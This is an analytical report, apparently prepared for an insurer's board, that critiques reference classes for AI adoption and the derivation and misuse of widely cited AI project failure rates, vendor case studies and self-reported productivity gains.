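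The comparison is stronger on causes, since ERP buyers also had to rearrange their work. But part of the delay in electrification came from buildings that lasted for decades. The insurer's old databases and supplier contracts will also delay it, though probably for years rather than decades.

A bigger problem is how the cases were chosen. People call steam, electricity and the computer general-purpose technologies because they changed the economy. A 1955 list of technologies expected to do so would probably have included nuclear power, which didn't. Every member of the class became transformative, so the class can't show how likely AI is to do the same.

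This reference class also gives little information about timing. If all three technologies took decades to pay off, the usual 95% confidence interval for the share of such technologies that are slow runs from about 29% to 100%. That interval assumes the three are a random sample, which they aren't. The adoption lags Comin and Hobijn estimated also shrank over time, so the base rate isn't stable.

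For a company, then, the electricity comparison is mainly a warning about what tends to go wrong. It doesn't provide a failure rate.

The claim that AI has no precedent leaves the board with no number unless its supporters propose another reference class. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI is more like social media, search engines or smartphones, which took years to take off. Those are reasonable precedents for an assistant that employees adopt on their own, but less so for a deployment that requires redesigning a process such as claims handling, which search engines did not.

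The AI Futures Project's comparison with a paralegal suggests a different reference class, the hiring of junior staff. An insurer that takes on temporary claims handlers trains them, checks their work and gives them harder cases as they improve, without rebuilding its software. This could be a useful guide to supervising an AI system, but a less useful one to how the system will fail. A temporary worker who is unsure can ask a colleague, and usually doesn't repeat the same mistake across thousands of claims in an afternoon.

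The most natural substitute is AI's own recent trend. Sarma and colleagues measure a task's length by how long it would take a human professional. They report that the length of task AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and that the latest data suggested the growth was speeding up. At the seven-month rate, task length would grow about 35-fold during a three-year project. The insurer should account for this growth when deciding which claims the system will be able to handle. But the trend measures capability, so it fails the test of matching outcomes as badly as David's productivity figures do.

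Narayanan and Kapoor also think that no reference class can be used to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Insurers can price car accidents from past accidents, they argue, but AI catastrophes have no useful record. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters estimate the risk of nuclear war with only one such conflict to go on. Those forecasters disagree a great deal, but they don't treat the risk as zero.

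A forecaster can consistently use electricity as a reference class for AI adoption and use no reference class for catastrophe, because these are different questions. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) also separates them in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, where he accepts the normal-technology view of the labour market but thinks AI's dangers are abnormal. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in their newsletter that they had never based their argument about misuse on slow diffusion, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything.

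### What each side would count as evidence against it

Narayanan and Kapoor have named some observations that would count against their view. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written with three of the *AI 2027* authors, they agree that their view will have failed if companies develop and deploy "strong AGI" within a decade. The term means AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, faster and more cheaply. In their guide, they also acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves recursively.

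The forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* gives a second-hand account of a nearer-term test. Narayanan would reportedly change his evaluation significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. That period is almost over, and he and his critics could easily disagree about whether today's agents qualify.

The *AI 2027* authors also conceded that until strong AGI arrives, AI will be a normal technology and industries will hand tasks over to it gradually. Their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, two to four years later than their medians when they published the scenario. They have revised their forecasts, but they don't say in the joint statement what would make them abandon their view. *AI is Not Normal Technology* holds that AI could transform the world slowly and still be unlike anything before it. That claim is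 harder to test, because no adoption figure could count against it.

Narayanan and Kapoor advise against planning for a compromise between the two views, and say that if they're wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong. If a planner gives an 80% chance to large gains arriving in 20 years and a 20% chance to their arriving in three, the average is almost 17 years, which neither scenario predicts. It makes more sense to plan for both scenarios.

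For a claims system due within two years, the choice matters less, because both groups expected gradual adoption over that period. But they have already been wrong about another shared prediction. In November 2025 they agreed that AI wouldn't be able to operate autonomously for long periods before strong AGI. By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan were writing with three colleagues about "mounting evidence" that agents could work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. That mistake was about capability, and adoption could still be gradual even while the models improve faster than either group expected.

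## What the published AI failure rates measure

The insurer's directors have probably heard a failure rate for AI, because the claim that 95% of AI pilots fail was one of the most repeated statistics of 2025. Other well-known estimates are 80% and 85%, while some surveys find that most AI projects succeed. The figures differ mainly because researchers asked different people about different outcomes and divided by different totals.

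### Where the 95% comes from

The claim comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from NANDA, an MIT project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. Between January and June 2025, the researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects.

The 95% figure covers only tools built or bought for a particular task, as the claims system would be. About 60% of organisations had investigated such a tool, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had successfully implemented one. So the 95% counted as failures includes about 80% that never ran a pilot and only 15% that ran one that fell short.

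The success rate depends on the denominator:

- Of all organisations, 5 in 100 succeeded, or 5%.
- Of those that investigated a tool, 5 in 60 succeeded, or 8.3%.
- Of those that piloted one, 5 in 20 succeeded, or 25%.

The software engineer Goedecke (2025), in *Is it worrying that 95% of AI enterprise projects fail?*, calculates the 8.3% and says that even this may be too low, since some firms may have sensibly rejected a tool after looking at it. The podcast host Wiblin (2026) prefers the 25%. He compares the 95% to a claim that nearly all Tinder users have failing marriages, when most of them have never been on a date.

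The insurer has already decided to run a pilot, so 25% is the closest of the three. But it is the share of firms that had a success, not the share of pilots that succeeded. Suppose each of those firms ran five pilots, all with the same independent chance of success. Then 25% of firms would have at least one success if each pilot's chance were 1 − 0.75^(1/5), or about 5.6%. The claim that 95% of pilots fail could therefore be nearly right, although the published data don't show it. The interviewers asked executives how many pilots they had launched since January 2024 and how many were now running at scale, but Challapally and colleagues didn't publish the totals.

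### What counted as success

Challapally and colleagues counted a task-specific tool as implemented if users or executives had remarked on its "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. This definition requires a large effect but little proof of it. It might exclude a tool that saves every claims handler ten minutes a day and include one that an executive praised but nobody measured.

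The methods appendix gives a different definition, deployment beyond the pilot with measurable performance indicators. The researchers measured returns six months after the pilot but found that large firms took nine months or longer to get from pilot to full implementation, so a large firm on a normal timetable could still have been installing its system when they checked. They acknowledge that the short window may understate success.

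Wiblin concludes that a quarter of custom AI applications "rapidly turn a profit". This overstates their success, because the 25% is a share of firms, not applications, and a gain in productivity was enough for a firm to qualify.

The report's summary describes the 5% in three inconsistent ways: 95% of organisations get "zero return", 5% of pilots extract millions in value, and 5% of organisations reach production. A firm that uses its tool daily and earns a little from it would count as reaching production but not as extracting millions.

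General-purpose chatbots did much better. About 80% of organisations had investigated one, 50% had piloted one and 40% had implemented one, so four in five organisations that piloted a chatbot implemented it. However, Challapally and colleagues define successful implementation only for task-specific tools. If they counted a chatbot as a success once a firm had deployed it, the difference in definitions explains part of the gap between that rate and the 25% for task-specific tools. "Zero return" also fits poorly with their finding that workers at over 90% of the companies regularly used personal AI tools for work.

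### How much 52 interviews can show

The researchers call these figures "directionally accurate". The figures come from interviews rather than company records, and sample sizes vary by category. If all 52 organisations answered, the 5% is about three of them and the 20% is about ten. The 95% confidence interval for three successes in 52 runs from about 1% to 16%. The interval for three in ten, the rate that matters most to the insurer, is wider, from about 7% to 65%.

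Another result in the report doesn't fit the funnel. Tools that firms developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, and tools they built themselves about 33%. The overall rate must therefore be between 33% and 67%, but only 25% of piloting firms succeeded in the funnel. The funnel's rate is probably lower because it required a marked and sustained effect, which is a harder standard to meet than deployment.

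The insurer also can't safely conclude that buying would double its chances. Challapally and colleagues warn that firms that choose partners may differ from those that build, for example in how well they buy software, and that organisations willing to discuss their AI problems may not be typical. All four authors work on AI agents, the kind of product the report recommends.

### How the 95% changed as people repeated it

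The figure became famous in August 2025, when Estrada (2025) wrote in *Fortune* that nearly all enterprise pilots were "stuck at the starting line". The headline presented the 95% as the share of pilots that "are failing". According to Wiblin, the story contributed to a fall in technology shares. He adds that journalists couldn't easily check it, because the report wasn't public and the link led to a form asking readers why they wanted a copy.

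Wiblin also noticed that *Fortune* described the research as 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, two to three times the real sample. The larger numbers reappear in the *AI Failure Pattern Library*, an online guide, and a year later in an evidence table in Costa's *The Deployment Wall* (2026).

Costa describes the outcome roughly correctly, as no measurable effect on profit. He models deployment as six gates, each of which stops some projects, and argues that moderate losses at each gate reproduce the low survival rate that NANDA observed. But if 60% of projects pass each gate, about 5% survive all six, and if 80% pass each gate, about 26% do. The model can produce either survival rate, so it doesn't support the lower one.

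*The Three-Ring Architecture* (Álvarez-Teleña and Díez-Fernández, 2026) changed the outcome, stating that about 95% of enterprise AI initiatives "fail to reach production". NANDA's own summary also put the share reaching production at 5%. The paper credits its figure to "multiple independent assessments" but cites only the NANDA report. It also argues that the rate has stayed the same through two waves of AI, so its cause must lie in how companies organise their systems, but one set of interviews from 2025 can't show that a rate has stayed the same.

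Others have also applied the 95% figure to industries that the researchers didn't study separately. *Only 5% of AI Projects Reach Production*, an Arizona State University page for game developers, applies it to AI pilots in game development. NANDA didn't publish a separate rate for games, and it named technology and media, the sectors closest to games, as the only two that AI had clearly disrupted.

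### Where the 80% and the 85% come from

People usually credit the 80% figure to RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024). The researchers interviewed 65 experienced data scientists and engineers about why AI projects fail. Interviews like these can reveal common causes, such as leaders underestimating the work of cleaning data, but not how often projects fail. The researchers mentioned the 80% figure only as background, introducing it with "by some estimates".

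The estimates behind the published failure rates are hard to find. *Keep Your AI Projects on Track* (Bojinov, 2023), a *Harvard Business Review* article, cites estimates "as high as 80%", almost double the rate for corporate IT projects a decade earlier, but gives no source. *The Modern-Day AI Executive* (Han and Ericksen, August 2022) cites "multiple published studies" for a rate of over 80%. *Want your company's A.I. project to succeed?* (Kahn, 2022), published a week before that, cites recent surveys in which business leaders put the rate at 83% to 92%, but doesn't name the surveys. That article is a profile of a chief executive who sells AI software.

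RAND's wording is close to Bojinov's, so he may have been its source, but nobody in this chain gives a sample or a definition of failure. The similar figures aren't independent confirmation, since the writers may have been repeating one another.

Later writers treated the 80% as RAND's own finding, though ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* refers to "research cited by RAND". Fraunhofer USA, a research organisation, dropped that qualification and cited RAND for the claim that more than 80% of AI projects fail. TechRadar's *Doomed to fail?* presented the figure as new research and added that most projects fail within 12 months. The closest match to the 12-month claim in RAND's table of contents is a recommendation that leaders commit each team to a problem for at least a year. *RAND und Gartner enthüllen Produktivitätslücke*, on the German business site MyBusinessFuture,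 replaced the 65 interviewees with a meta-analysis of 65 initiatives and gave the rate as 80.3%.

The 85% figure began as a forecast. Gartner (2018) predicted that through 2022, 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in data, algorithms or the teams managing them. A system that makes some errors can still save money overall. Gartner also reported that only 4% of chief information officers had implemented AI, so there were few completed projects to base a rate on. Packt's *Avoiding AI failure* describes how articles turned the forecast into a claim that 85% of AI and machine-learning projects "fail to deliver".

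The misreading may have been easier to believe because Gartner's 85% failure estimate for big data projects was already in circulation. Gahi compares that estimate with Gartner's 2024 prediction that 80% of data governance initiatives will fail by 2027. He treats the similarity as evidence that nothing has improved, but a prediction about 2027 can't show what has already happened.

### How many pilots companies abandon

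Surveys of what happened to pilots are more useful to the insurer, because a manager can usually tell whether a project stopped. Gartner (2022) found that 54% of AI projects moved from pilot to production on average. According to Unmistakable Media's *AI Project Failure Rate Analysis*, a 2024 Gartner survey put the share at 48% and the average time from prototype to production at eight months.

The same compilation has two figures from S&P Global Market Intelligence that people often confuse. In its 2025 survey, 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% a year earlier, and the average organisation had scrapped 46% of its proofs of concept before production. The 42% is a share of companies, so it doesn't directly measure how likely a single pilot is to fail. The 46% is closer to what the board wants. It means that at most 54% of proofs of concept reached production,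 since some were presumably still running.

The rise from 17% to 42% may reflect firms starting more pilots and expecting to drop most of them. Packt's *Why AI projects fail* quotes a practitioner at a drug company who makes a similar point. He says that over 80% of vaccines fail and that he doesn't hear people treating this as a scandal. Whatever the cause, a rate that more than doubles in a year is a poor base rate for a project that will finish two years from now.

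Deloitte surveyed 3,235 senior leaders in August and September 2025, and 25% of their organisations had moved at least 40% of their pilots into production. A company that moved 39% of its pilots into production would fall in the other 75%, so *Why AI projects fail*, a business blog post, misreads the figure when it says that three in four companies can't get past the pilot stage.

The answer does limit the average share of pilots that reached production to between 10% and about 55%. The average is 10% if a quarter of the companies moved exactly 40% of their pilots and the rest moved none, and about 55% if a quarter moved all of them and the rest moved just under 40%. Deloitte's result is therefore consistent with the Gartner and S&P figures, but also with much worse ones.

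Gartner also predicted in July 2024 that 30% of generative AI projects would be abandoned after proof of concept by the end of 2025. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of why organisations drop AI systems, lists the forecast among its references. Gartner's *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* later reported that the share was at least 50%. If so, Gartner was too optimistic, even though people accuse it of exaggerating failure. However, Gartner scored its own forecast without explaining how it counted, and the report's title equates abandonment with failure.

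These surveys suggest that about half of AI pilots reach production. One estimate in Unmistakable Media's compilation is far lower, at four of every 33 prototypes, or 12%. Part of the difference may come from what people call a prototype. The survival rate will be much lower if employees' weekend experiments count than if only projects with a budget do.

A single survey can also produce very different percentages depending on whether it counts projects or leaders. MyBusinessFuture reports that in Gartner's 2026 research on AI in IT infrastructure, one in five projects failed outright, and 57% of IT infrastructure leaders had seen at least one failure. The two figures are consistent because a leader with several projects is more likely to see at least one fail.

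### How many companies report a return

Reaching production doesn't guarantee a benefit. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect from AI on their operating profit, and the share was flat. A September 2025 study by the consultancy BCG, reported in the *AI Failure Pattern Library*, surveyed 1,250 people and found that 60% of companies generated no material value from AI and 5% created substantial value at scale.

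BCG's 5% is a share of all companies, including those with modest gains, so it doesn't confirm NANDA's 5%. About 35% more got some value from AI, though less than the top 5%. In total, about 40% of companies in BCG's survey reported some benefit, which agrees better with the 37% in McKinsey's.

Neither survey gives the chance that a particular deployment pays off. A gain in one department can be too small to show in the whole company's profit, and a respondent may wrongly credit AI with a profit that came from higher premiums.

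AI projects look much more successful in satisfaction surveys. In September 2018, seven months after it predicted that 85% of projects would deliver erroneous outcomes, Gartner (2018) reported that about 70% of 307 digital commerce organisations considered their AI projects very or extremely successful. Three quarters saw double-digit improvements in the outcomes they measured. The survey included only organisations that were using or piloting AI at the time, so it excluded any that had tried it and given up. Many of the measures were probably narrow, and a double-digit gain in advertisement clicks, for example, doesn't imply an equal gain in profit.

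Studies of company accounts avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on what managers think AI did. The census study of American factories found lower productivity and profit in the short run, and the much weaker study of US banks found the same for profit. These studies are better evidence about the average effect of adoption than any survey described here. But they compare companies that adopted AI with companies that didn't, so they can't show what share of deployments succeeded.

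### Whether 95% is ordinary for an IT project

Goedecke doesn't fully trust the 95%, but he argues that it would be unremarkable even if it were right, because most IT projects fail too. He cites a 2016 *Forbes* interview that put the failure rate of IT transformations at 84%, and a McKinsey finding that one IT project in 200 finishes on time and within budget. His most important comparison is with the Standish Group's CHAOS reports, whose 2015 edition put the failure rate at 61% overall and 98% for large, complex projects.

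Goedecke thinks AI projects belong in the large, complex category because the technology is new and engineers still disagree about how to build something as basic as a chatbot. The average private-sector IT project also lasts 2.4 years, but by his reckoning the first cheap, reliable model had been available for only a little more than a year when the NANDA report came out. He argues that AI deserves the same patience as databases, which nobody dismisses as hype when a database project fails.

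The two definitions of success measure different things, though he considers them close enough to compare. Under CHAOS, a project succeeds if it finishes in a reasonable time, stays within budget and satisfies its users. Under NANDA, it succeeds if it has a marked effect on productivity or profit. A claims system that arrives on time and within budget and pleases the handlers without making them faster would succeed under CHAOS and fail under NANDA. A system that costs twice its budget but halves the time per claim would fail under CHAOS and succeed under NANDA.

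The denominators don't match either. CHAOS counts projects, whereas NANDA's funnel counts organisations, 80 of every 100 of which never ran a pilot. Among those that did, the failure rate was 75%, which is the fairer number to compare with CHAOS's 61%. But only about ten organisations ran pilots, too few to show whether AI fails at a different rate from the ordinary IT projects in CHAOS.

It is also doubtful that most of the tools NANDA studied were large, complex projects. One interviewee's firm had spent $50,000 on software for analysing contracts, but she used ChatGPT instead. That failure has little in common with a government department's failure to replace its payroll system. Goedecke's point about time is stronger, but it suggests that many AI projects were unfinished, not that they failed at the usual rate.

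*A Brief History of the Waterfall Model* (2025) recounts the 1994 CHAOS results, in which 16% of projects succeeded, 31% failed outright, and 53% ran late, went over budget or delivered less than planned. Counting that last group as failures gives a failure rate of 84%, but many of its projects delivered a working system.

Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold, whose own review had found much smaller overruns than CHAOS reported, objected that Standish had mailed confidential surveys asking top IT executives to share failure stories, which would bias the results towards failure. Eveleens and Verhoef criticized the rates for depending on how generously companies estimate.

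Whether AI's failure rate looks normal depends on which IT failure rate it is compared with. Bojinov's claim that AI fails almost twice as often as IT did implies a rate of just over 40% for IT. Goedecke cites rates of 61%, 84% and 98%. Jørgensen estimated that only 10% to 20% of projects were unfinished or nearly useless. Gahi cites a BCG study of over 850 companies, which found that 35% of digital transformations succeed, so 65% don't. A 75% failure rate for AI pilots would be terrible compared with Jørgensen's figure, but the comparison is unfair to AI because NANDA required a marked effect, and a project can bring a reasonable benefit without one.

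A similar claim, that 70% of organisational change programmes fail, is often cited in these discussions as an established base rate. Management researcher Mark Hughes examined five published versions of it in 2011 and found no valid and reliable evidence for any of them, so it doesn't support the argument that AI's failure rate is normal.

Goedecke is right that a failure rate means little without a comparison, and that a high one wouldn't prove that AI is useless. But the evidence is too poor to show whether AI projects fail more often than other IT projects, less often, or about as often.

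### What each figure can be used for

For the insurer's claims pilot, the surveys of projects reaching production are the most useful starting point, and the 80% and 85% figures are of no use. The table includes the figures a board is most likely to hear.

| Figure | Outcome | Denominator | Design | Permissible use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (Challapally and colleagues) | Marked, sustained effect on productivity or profit | All organisations, including those that never tried | Interviews at up to 52 organisations | How few firms had got that far by mid-2025 |
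| 8.3% (same funnel) | Same | Organisations that investigated a custom tool | Same | Little, since some firms sensibly stopped looking |
| 25% (same funnel) | Same | Organisations that ran a pilot, perhaps ten | Same | A rough rate per firm, with a range of about 7% to 65% |
| 80% (RAND) | "Failure", undefined | Unknown | Repeated from earlier estimates | None as a rate; the interviews are useful on causes |
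| 85% (Gartner, 2018) | Erroneous outcomes | AI projects | Forecast | None |
| 54% (Gartner, 2022) and 48% (Gartner, 2024) | Reached production | AI projects | Surveys | Starting point for a pilot's chance of reaching production |
| 42% (S&P Global, in Unmistakable Media) | Abandoned most AI initiatives | Companies | Survey | How company behaviour changed from 2024 to 2025 |
| 46% (same source) | Scrapped before production | Proofs of concept at the average organisation | Same | Check on the production rates |
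| 25% (Deloitte, in the *AI Failure Pattern Library*) | Moved at least 40% of pilots into production | Organisations | Survey of 3,235 leaders | Limits of about 10% to 55% on the average share of pilots reaching production |
| 50% or more (Gartner) | Abandoned after proof of concept | Generative AI projects | Count with no published method | Weak check on the production rates |
| 37% (McKinsey, 2026) | Any effect on operating profit | Companies | Survey | Chance that a company reports a profit effect, not that a project pays |
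| 60% and 5% (BCG, in the *AI Failure Pattern Library*) | No material value; substantial value at scale | Companies | Survey of 1,250 people | The spread of results across companies |
| 70% (Gartner, 2018) | Very or extremely successful, in the users' opinion | Digital commerce organisations still using or piloting AI | Survey of 307 organisations | Satisfaction among firms that kept going |
| 61% (CHAOS 2015, in Goedecke) | Missed targets for time, budget or satisfaction | IT projects | Survey with disputed methods | None as a baseline for AI's effect on profit |

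## How vendor case studies and self-reports distort the record

Surveys at least reach some firms whose AI projects failed. The insurer's directors will also hear from the vendor, which will probably send them stories about customers happy with its claims system.

### How a success gets into the library

Suppose a rival insurer has bought the same system. To find a case study, the vendor's marketing team asks the sales staff which customers are pleased, and they suggest the ones with good results. If the rival is among them, its managers, lawyers and press office then have to approve the story. An executive who sponsored a successful project has good reason to approve it, since it advertises their judgement. If the project went badly, neither company gains by publishing an account of it.

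The vendor also wants to publish while the project is still newsworthy, so its case study tends to describe the first few weeks or months. After that, the vendor has little reason to check whether the customer still uses the system, and even less to take down a case study that brings in business, so the page can easily stay up after the deployment ends.

Counting case studies can mislead even when each one is accurate. In *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, Raynovich, of the analyst firm Futuriom, cites a database of more than 130 corporate successes to dispute the claim that 95% of AI pilots fail. The drug company Novo Nordisk, for example, says an AI documentation tool reduced the resources it needed by 80%. Raynovich admits the database favours successes and still concludes that a 95% failure rate is "just not possible". But 130 successes would be 5% of 2,600 deployments,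 and companies have surely attempted more than that, so the database is compatible with a 95% failure rate.

### What a thousand successes say about the success rate

The share of successes among published cases depends on three quantities:

share of published cases that are successes = s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b)

Published cases overstate the success rate when successes are more likely to be published than failures. Suppose that 25% of deployments succeed, and that the public learns of 40% of the successes and 2% of the failures. Out of 1,000 deployments, 100 successes and 15 failures would be published. About 87% of the published cases would be successes, although only 25% of all deployments succeeded.

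A reader who wants to work backwards from the 87% needs to know how much likelier a success is to be published than a failure. The calculation is simplest with odds, meaning successes divided by failures:

true odds = published odds × (b / a)

The published odds are 100 to 15, or about 6.7. The table shows which true success rates could lie behind them.

| How many times likelier a success is to be published | True success rate |
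|---|---|
| Equally likely | 87% |
| 5 times | 57% |
| 20 times | 25% |
| 100 times | 6% |

Nobody has measured this ratio for AI deployments, so the published share says almost nothing about the true rate.

A vendor's own case study library is even less informative because it includes no failures. With b at zero, the formula gives a published success rate of 100% for any true rate above zero. If a vendor publishes 40% of its successes and its library holds 1,000, it has had 2,500 successes. Its true success rate would be 83% if 3,000 customers had tried the product, and 5% if 50,000 had. The board should therefore ask the vendor how many customers started and how many still use the system, because more case studies wouldn't reveal either number.

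### Why risky projects look good

Published successes are also a poor guide to running a project. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), the management scholar Jerker Denrell argued that organisations learn from a biased sample of other organisations, because many of the failures have disappeared and books and the business press concentrate on the winners. Risky practices can then seem to improve performance even if they make no difference on average.

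Suppose 200 insurers install an AI claims system. Half have a handler check every payment, and each saves $1 million a year. The other half let the system pay claims unchecked. Fifty of these save $5 million each, and the other 50 lose $3 million each through wrong payments and fines. The average saving is $1 million either way. But the insurers that lost money shut their systems down, and a consultant who visits the insurers still using theirs finds that unchecked systems save five times as much as checked ones.

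People call a decision visionary when it turns out well and reckless when it turns out badly, even if the behaviour was much the same, according to an account of Denrell's work by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004). Denrell adds that chance affects any firm's results. A case study that credits bold leadership may describe the leaders correctly, but equally bold leaders may have run the projects that disappeared from the record.

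### Klarna's assistant after the announcement

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, published one of the most famous AI success stories in February 2024. It reported that its customer-service assistant had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two thirds of the total, and called this the work of 700 full-time agents. It also said that customers were as satisfied as with human agents and that the time to resolve a problem had fallen from 11 minutes to under two.

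Klarna's figure of 700 is an estimate of how many people would do the same work, so it depends on how many chats an agent can handle. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million chats take about 420,000 hours, a month's work for roughly 2,600 people handling one chat at a time. The lower figure makes sense if agents handle several chats at once or if much of the 11 minutes is waiting.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and ended up with "lower quality". Klarna started recruiting human agents again. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, treats this as the clearest example of a bold claim that failed a later test.

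That is only partly right. Fortune (2025) reported that Klarna was still not replacing employees who left, except for freelance customer-service agents. According to the trade site CX Dive, the assistant was still handling two thirds of inquiries, and Klarna had seen 25% fewer repeat issues since the launch. Klarna hoped the new recruits would replace some of its thousands of outsourced workers, so they weren't simply taking work back from the assistant. By early 2026, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, a weaker source, the company was claiming that the assistant did the work of more than 850 agents.

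A forecaster who asks whether the system was still in use two years later should count Klarna as a success, but one who asks whether it matched human quality should give more weight to the chief executive's later remark than to one month of satisfaction scores. People who compile successes and people who compile failures both cite the case. Sequoia Capital's page *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work* still has the 700 agents in its title and draws lessons for other founders from the assistant's success.

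### How a famous speed-up shrank

In a well-known 2022 experiment, GitHub's researchers timed 95 developers as they wrote a simple web server, an exercise that lasted about two hours. Those with Copilot, GitHub's programming assistant, took 55.8% less time. Michels and colleagues also describe a later experiment with 4,867 developers at three organisations, in which those with an AI assistant completed 26.1% more tasks a week, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

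Michels and colleagues say that the second study roughly halved the first figure, but the first figure measures time saved per task and the second measures additional tasks completed. A developer who needs 55.8% less time per task can do 126% more tasks in the same time, so the gain shrank by about four fifths, from 126% to 26%. Part of the drop is to be expected because developers spend only some of the week writing code. The insurer should expect a similar drop when a vendor measures the time taken to read a claim but the insurer cares about claims settled per week.

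### When outsiders tested the Epic sepsis model

A developer's figures can mislead even when they aren't exaggerated. Hundreds of US hospitals had installed Epic's 2018 model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before outside researchers found how many cases it missed. One of them said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan team used a clinical definition it thought meant more to patients.

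The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well partly by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected one.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The researchers measured how often the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 in its own tests. The outside researchers found 0.82 to 0.92, which broadly confirmed Epic's figures, and 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version.

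A nurse can't tell from that score how often an alert will be right. When the researchers set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of the sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Following Epic's advice, they also excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available. At Michigan this removed 30% of all sepsis cases, so the alerts would have caught about 42% of the total (0.6 × 0.7).

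As of August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version. The insurer could face the same disagreement over definitions. A claims vendor might count a payment as correct if the customer didn't appeal, while a regulator would ask whether it matched the policy.

### What people believe AI saves them

Vendors and employers often ask users whether AI tools help instead of measuring the effects. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout of AI coding agents, describes self-report as the most common evidence of developers' productivity. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, found positive effects more often in studies of perceptions than in objective measurements.

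The best-known test of such perceptions is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

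The programmers also logged the times themselves, usually while recording their screens. They could report how long a job took, but they were bad at guessing how long it would have taken under other conditions. An insurer that asks its handlers how many hours AI saves them is asking for that guess.

The 19% slowdown is out of date. METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025, in which ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 47 new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more) (METR, 2026). Michels and colleagues misread the 18% as another slowdown and reported that the original result had hardly changed.

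METR believes the real speed-up was larger, because the people and tasks that would have gained most from AI were left out of the experiment. Some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Among those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do unaided. One programmer didn't finish any of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. This bias is the opposite of the one in case studies, which leave out failures.

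Researchers can avoid the problem by not asking people to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design measures the gain from one model to the next but not the gain over having no AI.

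Self-reports are cheap to collect and sometimes the only evidence available. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because AI makes some tasks so quick that people take on work they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an attractive dashboard that nobody needs. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may well have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

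Personal estimates can also leave out the extra work that AI use creates for colleagues. Technical staff in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of AI spending by engineers, reported saving a median of nine hours in the previous week. The question covered only their own use of the tools, so the figure excluded time they spent on AI-generated material from other people. That time can be large. Data on 22,000 developers from the software-analytics vendor Faros AI, which Michels and colleagues cite, show tasks rising by 33.7% and code-review time by 441%. Similarly, a claims handler who drafts letters in half the time may be giving a supervisor twice as much to read.

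### Who gains from a high failure rate

Firms that sell data cleaning, governance or advice have an interest in reporting that most projects fail, because reported failures help sell their services. AI vendors likewise have an interest in reporting success.

Gartner, which sells research and advice, predicts that companies will cancel more than 40% of projects involving AI agents by the end of 2027. Young (2026), in *Adoption Telemetry*, points out that the press release gives no derivation and mentions only a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees about their investment plans. Young still uses the forecast, along with the 95% figure, to introduce his own method for measuring AI adoption. His footnotes call both numbers "directional", but his main text describes "near-universal disappointment". The method may be good, but his case for needing it rests partly on numbers he doesn't trust as measurements.

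Vendors can use the same survey to sell different products. Michels and colleagues cite a vendor-commissioned survey of more than 200 technology leaders in which 92% were confident that AI-generated code was ready for production, and 81% reported more production problems linked to such code. A company selling coding assistants would quote the first figure, and one selling testing tools would quote the second.

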